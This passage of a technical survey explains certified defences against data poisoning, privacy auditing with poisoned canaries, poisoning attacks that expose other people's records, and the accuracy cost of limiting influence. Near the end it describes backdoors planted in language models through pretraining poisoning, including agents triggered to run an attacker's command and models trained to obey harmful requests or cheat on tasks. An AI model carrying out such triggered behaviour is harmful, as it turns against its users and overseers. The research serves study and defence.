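The new method outperformed RAB, a defence from 2023 that adds noise to the whole training set without sampling it, on a task with only two kinds of digits. With edits and triggers of size up to 1, RAB could certify nothing useful once the attacker controlled more than 0.5 per cent of the data, while the new method still certified correct predictions for over 45 per cent of test images at 2 per cent. RAB has to mask all the poisoned examples at once, so its noise must grow with the square root of their total number. With sampling, the noise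 needed depends only on how many poisoned examples reach an average model. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each model is trained on 100, that number is one, and a tenth of the noise is enough.

When the attacker could also change labels, heavy noise on both images and labels extended the certificates on the same task to cover changes to 3.5 per cent of the data. Label noise helped only when the task had two classes. An image has hundreds of pixels and remains readable when each is slightly noisy, but a wrong label removes the only information about the right answer.

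### Bounding every model an attacker could produce

Both smoothing methods need many trained models. *Abstract Gradient Training*, from November 2025, instead certifies a single model. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues compute a region that contains every set of parameters that training could produce if an attacker changed up to n examples. If every model in that region gives the same answer for an input, no such attack can change the prediction.

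In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each parameter. Suppose one step uses five examples, whose gradients for one parameter are −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is 0.2. The training method clips every gradient component to the range from −1 to 1, and the attacker may replace one example. Replacing −0.3 with 1 gives the highest possible average, 0.46, and replacing 0.6 with −1 gives the lowest, −0.12. After this step, the parameter lies in an interval, so in the next step even the gradients of untouched examples are uncertain. The program tracks these intervals throughout training.

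This method also requires clipping. Without it, a single replaced example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, and no finite interval would contain the result. But the method needs no noise, because the program bounds the outcome of one particular training run, in which the starting parameters, the order of the data and the settings must stay fixed.

The intervals are quick to compute, usually increasing training time by less than a factor of two, but they can become very wide. This is because the method computes a separate worst case for each parameter, although a real attacker would have to choose the same n examples for all of them. It also assumes the attacker can change n examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required large batches or few passes over the data, and that guarantees were weaker for tasks with more than two classes. They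 also describe an exact version that encodes training as one large optimisation problem. Solving it takes far too long for large models, so they developed several compromises between the exact and interval methods.

The same region is useful for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular examples from a trained model. If the attacker can only delete up to n examples, the region contains every model the developer could get by training without them. A prediction that is the same across the region therefore wouldn't change if the developer removed any set of up to n examples and retrained.

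A poisoning certificate can also reduce the noise needed for private predictions. Sosnin and colleagues use smooth sensitivity, which needs less noise than the worst possible dataset would require if the prediction is stable around the actual data. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Noise for the worst case has a scale of 1, which makes a single answer unreliable. If replacing any 20 training points cannot change the answer, smooth sensitivity lowers the scale only to about 0.88. If replacing any 100 cannot change it, the scale is about 0.03, and the noise almost never alters the answer. A stronger poisoning certificate therefore makes the private prediction more accurate. The developer still has to keep the model secret, and each answer still uses up some of the privacy budget.

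### What the certified models reveal

A poisoning certificate from DP-SGD applies to the majority label over all possible training runs. The developer has to train many models to estimate that label, but DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers only one run, and each additional model reveals a little more about the people in the training data.

The table below uses the hand calculation for CIFAR-10. Even if every model predicts the same label, a limited number of models gives only a lower bound on that label's true share, at 99.9 per cent confidence. The last column gives the privacy guarantee, with δ = 0.00001, if the developer releases all the models.

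| Models | Proven share of the winning label | Changes covered | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | none | 0.15 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 31 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 51 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 67 | 31 |

With the 10,000 models that Rose and Oprea trained for each of their MNIST ensembles, the privacy guarantee would be almost meaningless. Publishing only the majority labels may reveal less than publishing the models, but standard accounting doesn't give a smaller ε for it. Adding noise to the vote, as PATE does, is also less effective here because one person's record could influence every vote, not just one.

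Saxena and colleagues list the computing time for many models as a limitation but don't discuss the loss of privacy. They use differential privacy only as a mathematical tool for proving robustness. Rose and Oprea likewise present their method as a defence against poisoning. Random sampling on its own gives very poor privacy. If each model trains on 100 of 60,000 examples, one person's record is in a given sample with probability 0.17 per cent. When it is, sampling does not limit how much the model reveals about it. Partition voting is worse on this measure, because with 100 models, one record affects a randomly chosen model with probability 1 per cent.

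A developer who wants both privacy and robustness could release just one DP-SGD model. That model keeps its ε of 0.15, and the same accounting limits how much poisoning can change the probability of a prediction. If 99 per cent of clean training runs would label a photograph "cat", then after 20 changes to the data a single run still does so with a probability of at least 91 per cent. The developer has to train many other models on the same data to find the 99 per cent figure. Those models can remain secret, but the figure depends on everyone's records, so publishing it exactly would leak information, as would publishing PATE's data-dependent ε.

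## What do poisoning attacks reveal about privacy?

A privacy proof limits how much poisoning can change a model, so an attack that exceeded the limit would show that the proof was wrong. A weaker attack is also informative, because its success puts a floor under the true ε. Suppose that inserting k records raises the chance of some visible effect, such as a working backdoor, from p₀ to p₁. By group privacy, p₁ is at most e^(kε) · p₀ when δ = 0, so

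ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k

If one poisoned record raises the chance of a given outcome from 2 to 40 per cent, ε is at least 3.0. If the same rise takes four records, ε is at least 0.75. The first result would disprove a developer's claim that ε = 1, but the second would not.

### Measuring privacy with poison

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used this inequality to test, or audit, DP-SGD. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, counted how often the effect appeared in each group, and allowed for sampling error. The number of runs limits what such a test can prove. Even if the effect appears in every poisoned model and in no clean one, 500 runs of each show with 99 per cent confidence only that ε is at least 4.54/k.

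Ordinary backdoors were poor tools for measuring privacy loss. On pictures of clothes, a standard backdoor gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11 for training with clipping and no noise, which has no privacy guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues instead designed poison that pushes the model in a direction where clean data hardly vary, so its effect is still detectable after clipping. For training on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, this poison gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference.

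Training usually starts from random parameters, and this randomness also hides the effect of poison. These are the floors for a small neural network on the pictures of clothes, with a clipping limit of 1:

| Proven ε | Same starting parameters every time | Usual random start | Twice the usual randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
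| No guarantee (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The last row shows why a low floor is not evidence of good privacy. A method with no privacy guarantee had a floor of only 0.09 with a very random start, but with a fixed start its floor was 4.54, the highest value measurable with 500 runs.

The clipping limit C also affected the results. DP-SGD scales its noise to C, so the proven ε doesn't depend on C. But at a proven ε of 4 and the usual random start, the floor was 0.54 with C = 2 and 0.08 with C = 0.5. Raising the proven ε from 4 to 16 increased the floor by less than two thirds at every clipping limit. This fits the backdoor experiments, in which clipping often protected more than noise did.

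Later audits came closer to the proven values. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) started training from the worst parameters they could construct, since the privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting parameters. At a proven ε of 10, they measured an ε of 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR10 without looking inside the model.

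An audit can also reveal mistakes. If a program is supposed to guarantee ε = 1 but an audit gives a lower bound of 3, the program or the proof almost certainly contains an error. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) recommends that developers include audits in their routine software tests.

### Audits with a single training run

Training hundreds of models takes too much compute for large systems. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit a training method's privacy by running it once. The auditor creates many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and can skip those that are uncertain.

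If δ = 0, differential privacy limits the accuracy of these guesses to that of randomised response, e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. That success rate corresponds to ε = 1.39. After allowing for chance, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at least 1.16.

Steinke and colleagues include or exclude each canary independently, which makes one run with many canaries almost as informative as many runs with one canary each. The auditor therefore doesn't have to rely on group privacy, which would shrink the lower bound on ε in proportion to the number of canaries. On CIFAR10 with a proven ε of 4, their audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 when the auditor could see the model's parameters at every step.

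Two later methods raise the lower bound on privacy loss that an audit can prove from a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger membership inference attack to make the guesses. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the strength of each canary's signal, which an auditor discards by reducing the signal to a yes-or-no guess.

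In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) went back to training many models, 200 with a canary and 200 without. They considered an auditor who can plant a picture but sees only the final model. At a proven ε of 10, a mislabelled picture gave an estimated ε of 0.47 on CIFAR10 and 2.45 on MNIST. The poison that Jagielski and colleagues designed gave 2.93 on CIFAR10 and 3.46 on MNIST. These estimates are not proven lower bounds, because Modi and colleagues used statistical shortcuts that can make them too high.

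Other researchers have come within 30 per cent of the proven ε, as Modi and colleagues note, so the gap between 3 and 10 doesn't mean that the proof is loose. Some of them did so by giving the auditor more power, such as free choice of a canary's gradients. A developer who could rule out such powers might be able to prove a smaller ε, but nobody has done this for ordinary neural networks.

### Poison that exposes other people

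Auditors measure how much a model reveals about the poisoned records themselves. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning can also expose other people's records. The attacker adds data before training and afterwards can only query the finished model. The attacker already knows a particular record, or one very like it, and wants to find out whether that record was in the training data.

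To succeed, the attacker has to increase the record's influence, which is different from making the model memorise it. Tramèr and colleagues did this by adding copies of the record with a wrong label. A model trained on these copies learns the wrong answer, and the owner's correctly labelled record then contradicts them. This makes an ordinary record an outlier, and outliers have a large influence. If the attacker added correctly labelled copies, the model would learn the record well whether or not the owner's copy was there, so membership would become harder to detect.

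For example, without poison, models that had trained on a certain picture of a ship gave the correct label a confidence of 99.99 to 100 per cent. Models that hadn't trained on it gave 99.98 to 100 per cent, so the attacker could learn almost nothing. With 16 poisoned copies, models that had trained on the original gave 0.4 to 28.5 per cent, and those that hadn't gave 0 to 2.4 per cent. An attacker who saw a confidence above 2.4 per cent could then tell that the original was in the training data.

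Tramèr and colleagues proved that the attack can work perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple model that labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. The attacker can add examples that make the vote so close that the target record decides it, so the label reveals whether the record is present. The target is like a no voter in the earlier ballot of 501 to 500, except that the attacker arranged the close result.

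Neural networks are less predictable, but the attack still worked well on them. On CIFAR10, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, membership inference detected 7 per cent of members without poison and 59 per cent with eight poisoned copies per target. The eight copies for one target made up 0.03 per cent of the training set. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 pictures at once to save time, so the total amount of poison was much larger, but the results were similar with 50 targets.

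The attack did the most harm to the people who had been safest. For the 5 per cent of pictures that were hardest to detect, four poisoned copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. The rate for the 5 per cent that were easiest to detect hardly changed, because the attack already detected 73 per cent of them without poison. Having a record that looks ordinary therefore doesn't reliably protect a person.

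Poisoned data also helped attackers recover information they didn't already have. In a dataset of personal details, it raised the share of women whom the attacker could identify as female from 1 to 30 per cent, again with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. In a small language model, the attacker typically needed 230 guesses to find a secret six-digit number, down from 9,018 without poisoning. The attacker had to add 64 poisoned passages and also choose the text that came before the number.

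An attacker who controls half the training data can weaken the privacy of all the other records at once. This could happen if two hospitals train a model together and one of them is malicious. On CIFAR10, such an attack raised the detection rate across all the victim's records from 9 to 16 per cent. Using cryptography to hide the hospitals' data from each other wouldn't prevent the attack, because the malicious hospital can follow the protocol and still choose harmful data.

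The same attack works on models that learn from examples in their prompt instead of through training. *TabPATE* (2026) reports tests using rows from tables, such as credit records, as these examples. With 20 mislabelled copies of the target, the average AUC of membership inference rose from 0.73 to 0.96. The effect varied a lot between datasets. The AUC rose from 0.66 to 1.00 on German credit records, but only from 0.60 to 0.83 on blood transfusion data. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, ten copies reduced the detection rate on the transfusion data from 1.1 per cent to zero, while 20 copies raised it to 15 per cent.

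### Guarantees on poisoned data

A record's influence depends on the rest of the data, so a limit measured on clean data can fail once an attacker adds poison. The ship picture would have seemed safe to a developer who measured its influence using only clean data. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its limit holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that contain poison.

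The differential privacy guarantee also keeps its full strength when the attacker wants to expose one person. The two datasets being compared both contain the poison and differ only in that person's record, so the factor is e^ε rather than e^(kε), even if the attacker supplies half the data.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can detect at most 0.27 per cent of members, however much poison the attacker adds. With ε = 4, the limit is 5.5 per cent, which is below the 7 per cent that Tramèr and colleagues reached even without poison. With ε = 8, the limit exceeds 100 per cent. Training with a small ε can thus protect each person's privacy from an attacker with thousands of poisoned records, although the same attacker may still be able to plant a backdoor in the model.

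Tramèr and colleagues expected differential privacy to stop their attack, but they tested a simpler defence that limits each example's loss and adds no noise. A limit of 1 greatly weakened the targeted attack, and using more than one poisoned copy weakened it further. But ordinary membership inference still worked almost as well, and the limit did nothing against an attacker who controlled half the training data. A limit of 0.001 reduced ordinary membership inference nearly to guessing, but poisoning could still triple its success rate, and the model's accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent.

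### Removing the most exposed records

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that deleting the records that leak most, which a developer might do to avoid the drawbacks of private training, works much less well than one would expect. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR10 to measure how exposed each of its 50,000 pictures was to membership inference, then removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models.

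At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the attack originally detected 1.5 per cent of all members, but only 0.1 per cent of members among the 45,000 safer pictures. After the exposed records were removed, it detected 0.6 per cent of members among the same 45,000, so the removal had left some of the safer pictures more exposed.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The smaller dataset wasn't the cause, because removing 5,000 random pictures had almost no effect. They also tested whether a model has a fixed capacity for memorising outliers, which the removal might have freed for other pictures. If so, adding 5,000 mislabelled pictures from another collection should have used up that capacity and made the remaining pictures safe again, but it didn't.

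Their results suggest that unusual pictures protect the privacy of similar ones. If a dataset contains several that are alike, a model can learn something about each from the others, so no single one has much influence. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the accuracy of membership inference on a similar picture from 66 to 81 per cent.

This matters for machine unlearning, because deleting one person's data may expose someone else. An attacker who can request deletions could choose them to expose a particular target. When Carlini and colleagues removed 25 chosen pictures for each of ten targets that had been very safe, the attacker's average advantage over guessing rose from 0.02 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. They conclude that an audit based on membership inference applies only to the exact dataset the model was trained on. *SoK* adds that such audits find only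 the points that are currently most vulnerable.

### Filtering with a privacy proof

Modi and colleagues point out that existing filters for poisoned data rely on statistics of the whole dataset and need roughly 1 per cent of it to be poisoned. The eight copies on CIFAR10 made up about a thirtieth of that share. Such filters can also invalidate a privacy proof. Suppose a filter removes every salary more than two standard deviations from the mean. Adding one enormous salary increases the standard deviation, so the filter may keep a dozen high salaries that it would otherwise have removed. Two datasets that differed in one record before filtering would then differ in twelve.

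Modi and colleagues designed a filter that avoids this. It scores each record using only that record and the current private model, for instance by the size of the record's gradient, and removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring records. Suppose it removed the highest of five salaries of 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40 thousand, leaving 30, 32, 35 and 38. If 1,000 replaced the 30, the filter would remove the 1,000 and leave 32, 35, 38 and 40. The filtered datasets still differ in only one record. Modi and colleagues proved that DP-SGD therefore keeps the same ε with this filter.

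At a proven ε of 10, the filter reduced the estimates for the poison of Jagielski and colleagues from 2.93 on CIFAR10 and 3.46 on MNIST to zero. It removed about a tenth of the training data in each case, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In another test at the same ε, accuracy on shopping records fell further, from 87.7 to 83.1 per cent. Modi and colleagues also looked for an onion effect and reported that no other record became as exposed as a canary is without the filter.

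But the guarantee is still only ε = 10, because the proof doesn't count any privacy the filter adds. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered models are more private than the proof shows, or current audits miss some of what the models leak.

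## What does limiting influence cost, and can language models bear it?

Most ways of limiting influence make models less accurate. Modi and colleagues' filter, for example, lowered accuracy on shopping records by almost five percentage points. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a model may have only one example to learn something useful from.

### Learning from a single example

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) turned this idea into a theorem. It treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups. Photographs of birds, for instance, include hundreds of species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In such a dataset, many subgroups appear exactly once. If a model learns the label of a subgroup's only example, it will probably also label later examples from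 that subgroup correctly.

But a lone example may also be an oddity that will never come up again. The model can't tell which it is, so the value of learning it depends on how common such subgroups are on average. If α is the frequency of a subgroup and the dataset has n examples, the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

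where E is the average over subgroups. Feldman proved that each lone example a model fails to fit raises its expected error rate by at least τ₁ above the best possible.

In his numerical example, there are 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are alone in their subgroup. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15 per cent, and a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. If hardly any subgroups had a frequency near 1/n, the increase in error would be negligible.

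The argument also applies to some wrong labels. When a mislabelled photograph is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the data contradicts the label, so the best strategy is to learn it. Poisoners can exploit this by supplying the only examples of some kind.

Differential privacy prevents a model from fitting lone examples reliably. Suppose that, given the rest of the data, all ten possible labels for an example are equally likely. Feldman shows that a private method then predicts the example's own label with probability at most e^ε/10 + δ. At ε = 1 this bound is about 27 per cent, and in the numerical example it lowers the accuracy of any private method by nearly 6 percentage points.

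A defence against poisoning that limits every point's influence lowers accuracy on rare cases for the same reason, even if the developer isn't seeking privacy. Feldman considers methods in which changing one training point changes the probability of any prediction by at most γ, a form of uniform stability that limits poisoning. Such a method fits the lone example with probability at most 1/10 + γ.

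The restriction loosens quickly when a subgroup has more examples. By group privacy, the limit for a subgroup with two examples is e^(2ε)/10, or 74 per cent at ε = 1, and with three examples it exceeds 100 per cent. Because the limit rises this quickly, group privacy is weak protection against coordinated poison, but a private model can also learn from small groups of honest examples.

Feldman's model is idealised. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

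### What memorised examples are worth

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. To measure memorisation, they trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the data, so that for any image they could compare the models that had trained on it with those that hadn't. Removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

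Memorisation was common. In CIFAR-100, training on an image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by more than 25 percentage points for 18,099 of the 50,000 images. In ImageNet, the increase was at least 30 points for about 32 per cent of the images. Removing these ImageNet images from the training set reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random ones, but only by about 0.8 points.

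The evidence from individual pairs of images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on those 888 test images from 72 to 45 per cent. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent, and these test images accounted for nearly all of that drop.

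Some of these pairs are artefacts of data collection. When the influence was above 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The set has many examples of each digit and little variety, so a model rarely needs any particular example. This helps explain why voting and private training lose so little accuracy on MNIST, and why those results may be a poor guide to harder tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can also help a model combine rare features in new ways.

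### Who loses accuracy

If rare examples need the most influence, limiting influence should hurt rare groups most. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this pattern in several tasks. In one, they cut the number of eights in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinarily trained model still classified 97 per cent of eights and 99 per cent of twos correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, accuracy fell to 98 per cent on twos and 77 per cent on eights.

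Accuracy on eights was 93 per cent with either clipping or noise alone, but it dropped further when the two were combined. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the eights and less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping shortened the gradients of the eights more. These few clipped gradients were then too small to stand out from the noise.

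They found similar effects for people. In a model that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. In a model that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, private training reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English. The size of a group wasn't the only factor. On photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare in the data.

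Feldman's theory predicts such differences. He compares two groups, each with 5,000 equally varied subgroups. One group has 50,000 examples and the other has 10,000. With ten classes and ε ≈ 1.8, privacy lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one.

Giving rare examples more weight is a common remedy for unbalanced data, but it also gives each of those examples more influence, which DP-SGD's privacy proof doesn't allow for. Researchers have therefore tried to change DP-SGD, starting with *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a later variant, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, and measures how much more accuracy one group loses to privacy than another. Closing that gap would still leave some loss, because Feldman's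 bound applies to every private method.

### Choosing a clipping limit

Oprea and Jagielski found that noise does the most harm to the same unusual examples that are most vulnerable to poisoning. Rare clean examples and poisoned ones both often have large gradients, so a developer who lowers the clipping limit to weaken the poison also discards information from the rare ones.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse this trade-off. In a simple version, a model learns the average of some quantity whose honest values exceed u with a probability of about u^(−q). A small q means that very large values are fairly common. The developer clips every value to a limit τ, and an attacker controls a fraction η of the data. Leaving out constants:

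- Clipping removes the part of the honest values above τ, which biases the average by τ^(−(q−1)).
- Poisoned values at the limit move the average by ητ.
- The two errors are equal when τ = η^(−1/q), and each is then η^(1−1/q).

The model's extra loss grows with the square of the error, so it is about η^(2−2/q). If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned and q = 2, the best limit is 10 and the extra loss is about 0.01. If extreme honest values were so rare that clipping them did almost no harm, the extra loss would be closer to η², or 0.0001. Rare but informative data therefore make poisoning more harmful, even when the developer uses the best limit. Halder and colleagues also show that when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of data, the extra loss rises to about η^(q/(q+2)), which is 0.1 in this example.

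### Ways to reduce the cost

More data and larger batches reduce the accuracy lost to noise. In DP-SGD, a batch ten times larger makes the noise in the average gradient ten times smaller. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between eights and twos. But their dataset had a fixed size, so larger batches used each image more often and raised ε. A developer with ten times as much data can use batches ten times larger without using any example more often.

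Pre-training on public data also reduces the accuracy lost by limiting influence. A model pre-trained on images of birds can often predict the label of an unfamiliar bird, so fewer examples fall under Feldman's bound, which applies only to labels that the model can't predict from other data.

The choice of public data matters too. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing how much text to take from each of 16 public sources. In one experiment, a 355-million-parameter language model was then fine-tuned privately on emails from Enron. At ε = 1, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about 13 per cent lower with the chosen mixture than with equal amounts from every source.

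Other researchers have improved private fine-tuning. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second program to adjust the clipping limits and the noise during fine-tuning. Yuncheng Wu's *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that earlier methods left a substantial gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning selectively gives better accuracy than those methods at the same ε. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code.

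Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If a model memorised someone's address during pre-training, fine-tuning it privately doesn't remove the address, or a backdoor that somebody planted in the public pre-training text.

### Why 250 documents are enough

In an average or a regularised regression over n records, each record's influence falls in proportion to 1/n. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect a language model at every model size they tried. If influence fell as 1/n in language models too, an attacker would need twenty times as many poisoned documents to have the same effect on a model trained on twenty times as much text.

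The experiment used 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of training text and number of poisoned documents. The attack's success was measured by the perplexity of the models' output, which rises as the text becomes less predictable. Perplexity rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeable gibberish.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. The researchers continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned examples meant to make it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples it had trained on, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

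Feldman's subgroups may explain this. The poisoned documents form a subgroup of their own, and what the model learns about a subgroup depends largely on how many examples of it the model has seen. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they teach the model almost nothing about what should follow it. Adding more of them reduces the poisoned documents' share of the data but doesn't contradict them. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

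Overall damage to a model does depend on the fraction of its training data that is poisoned. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with a larger share of poison and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned fraction. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker has to compete with all the clean data, whereas a backdoor only has to change what the model does after the trigger.

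Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text and used only clean data afterwards. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary use, these were the attack's success rates after all the later training, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts:

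| Model parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones were more vulnerable to the same share of poison. The rates were much lower, from 2.1 to 10.5 per cent, when the trigger was a rare string. The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when the poison was only 0.0005 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens.

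An attacker may also need many more than 250 attempts to get 250 documents into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that the attacker would have to post on 100,000 to a million web pages, because only a small fraction of them would end up in the training data. The paper describes this as feasible with automated posting.

Diluting poisoned data may not reliably help when the total amount of data stays the same. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can strengthen the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. One of its experiments used 17 training sets of 970 examples each, and the share of examples that taught the model to cheat on tasks ranged from 0% to 100%.

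### A language model trained privately from the start

Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest openly available language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD on web pages, code and scientific articles, using a noise multiplier of 0.61 and 100,000 steps. An average batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. With batches this large, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient is only about a millionth of the clipping limit. Such batches require a great deal of computation. Training ran on 2,048 specialised chips, and the team chose short sequences partly to keep the computation manageable. They also ran smaller experiments to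 work out how model size, training length and noise affect the final loss, and used the results to predict VaultGemma's loss to within 1 per cent.

These are some of its scores, in per cent, beside those of two models trained without privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
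| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older data and training recipe.

The gap is largest for trivia, as expected if private training makes it harder to learn facts that appear in few documents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual claims in the models' writing were correct. On AI topics, the share was 52 per cent for Gemma 3, 43 per cent for VaultGemma and 28 per cent for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 40 per cent, barely above GPT-2's 39 and well below Gemma 3's 50.

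The privacy guarantee allows a model to learn many rare facts. Suppose that without any relevant text, a model would answer a trivia question correctly one time in a thousand. At ε = 2, one sequence containing the answer can raise this chance to at most 0.7 per cent, and three can raise it to at most 40 per cent. With four, the guarantee no longer sets a limit. VaultGemma's poor trivia score is therefore probably due more to DP-SGD and the model's limited size than to the definition of privacy, so better private training methods might improve it.

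Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation by taking about a million samples from its training data, giving the model 50 tokens from each, and checking whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no matches within 10 per cent of the original text. The same test detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model and in Gemma 3.

### What counts as one record?

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one. If someone's blog fills 50 sequences, the factor for the whole blog is e^100. Copies also count separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

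A developer can choose to protect a larger unit than a single sequence. The experiment with Enron's emails protected each user's entire contribution, so a person with a thousand emails had the same guarantee as a person with one. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts instead. To protect whole users, developers must know which records belong to whom, and they usually don't know this for text from the open web. Protecting whole users also requires more noise for the same ε, because one user can contribute much more than one sequence.

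The choice also affects protection against poisoning. If all of an attacker's documents come from one account and the guarantee covers accounts, they count as one record. If it covers sequences, the guarantee at ε = 2 allows 250 poisoned sequences to multiply the chance of any outcome by up to e^500, about 10²¹⁷, which is too weak a limit to be useful against a backdoor. Even for an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance on clean data, the bound reaches 100 per cent with 11 poisoned sequences.

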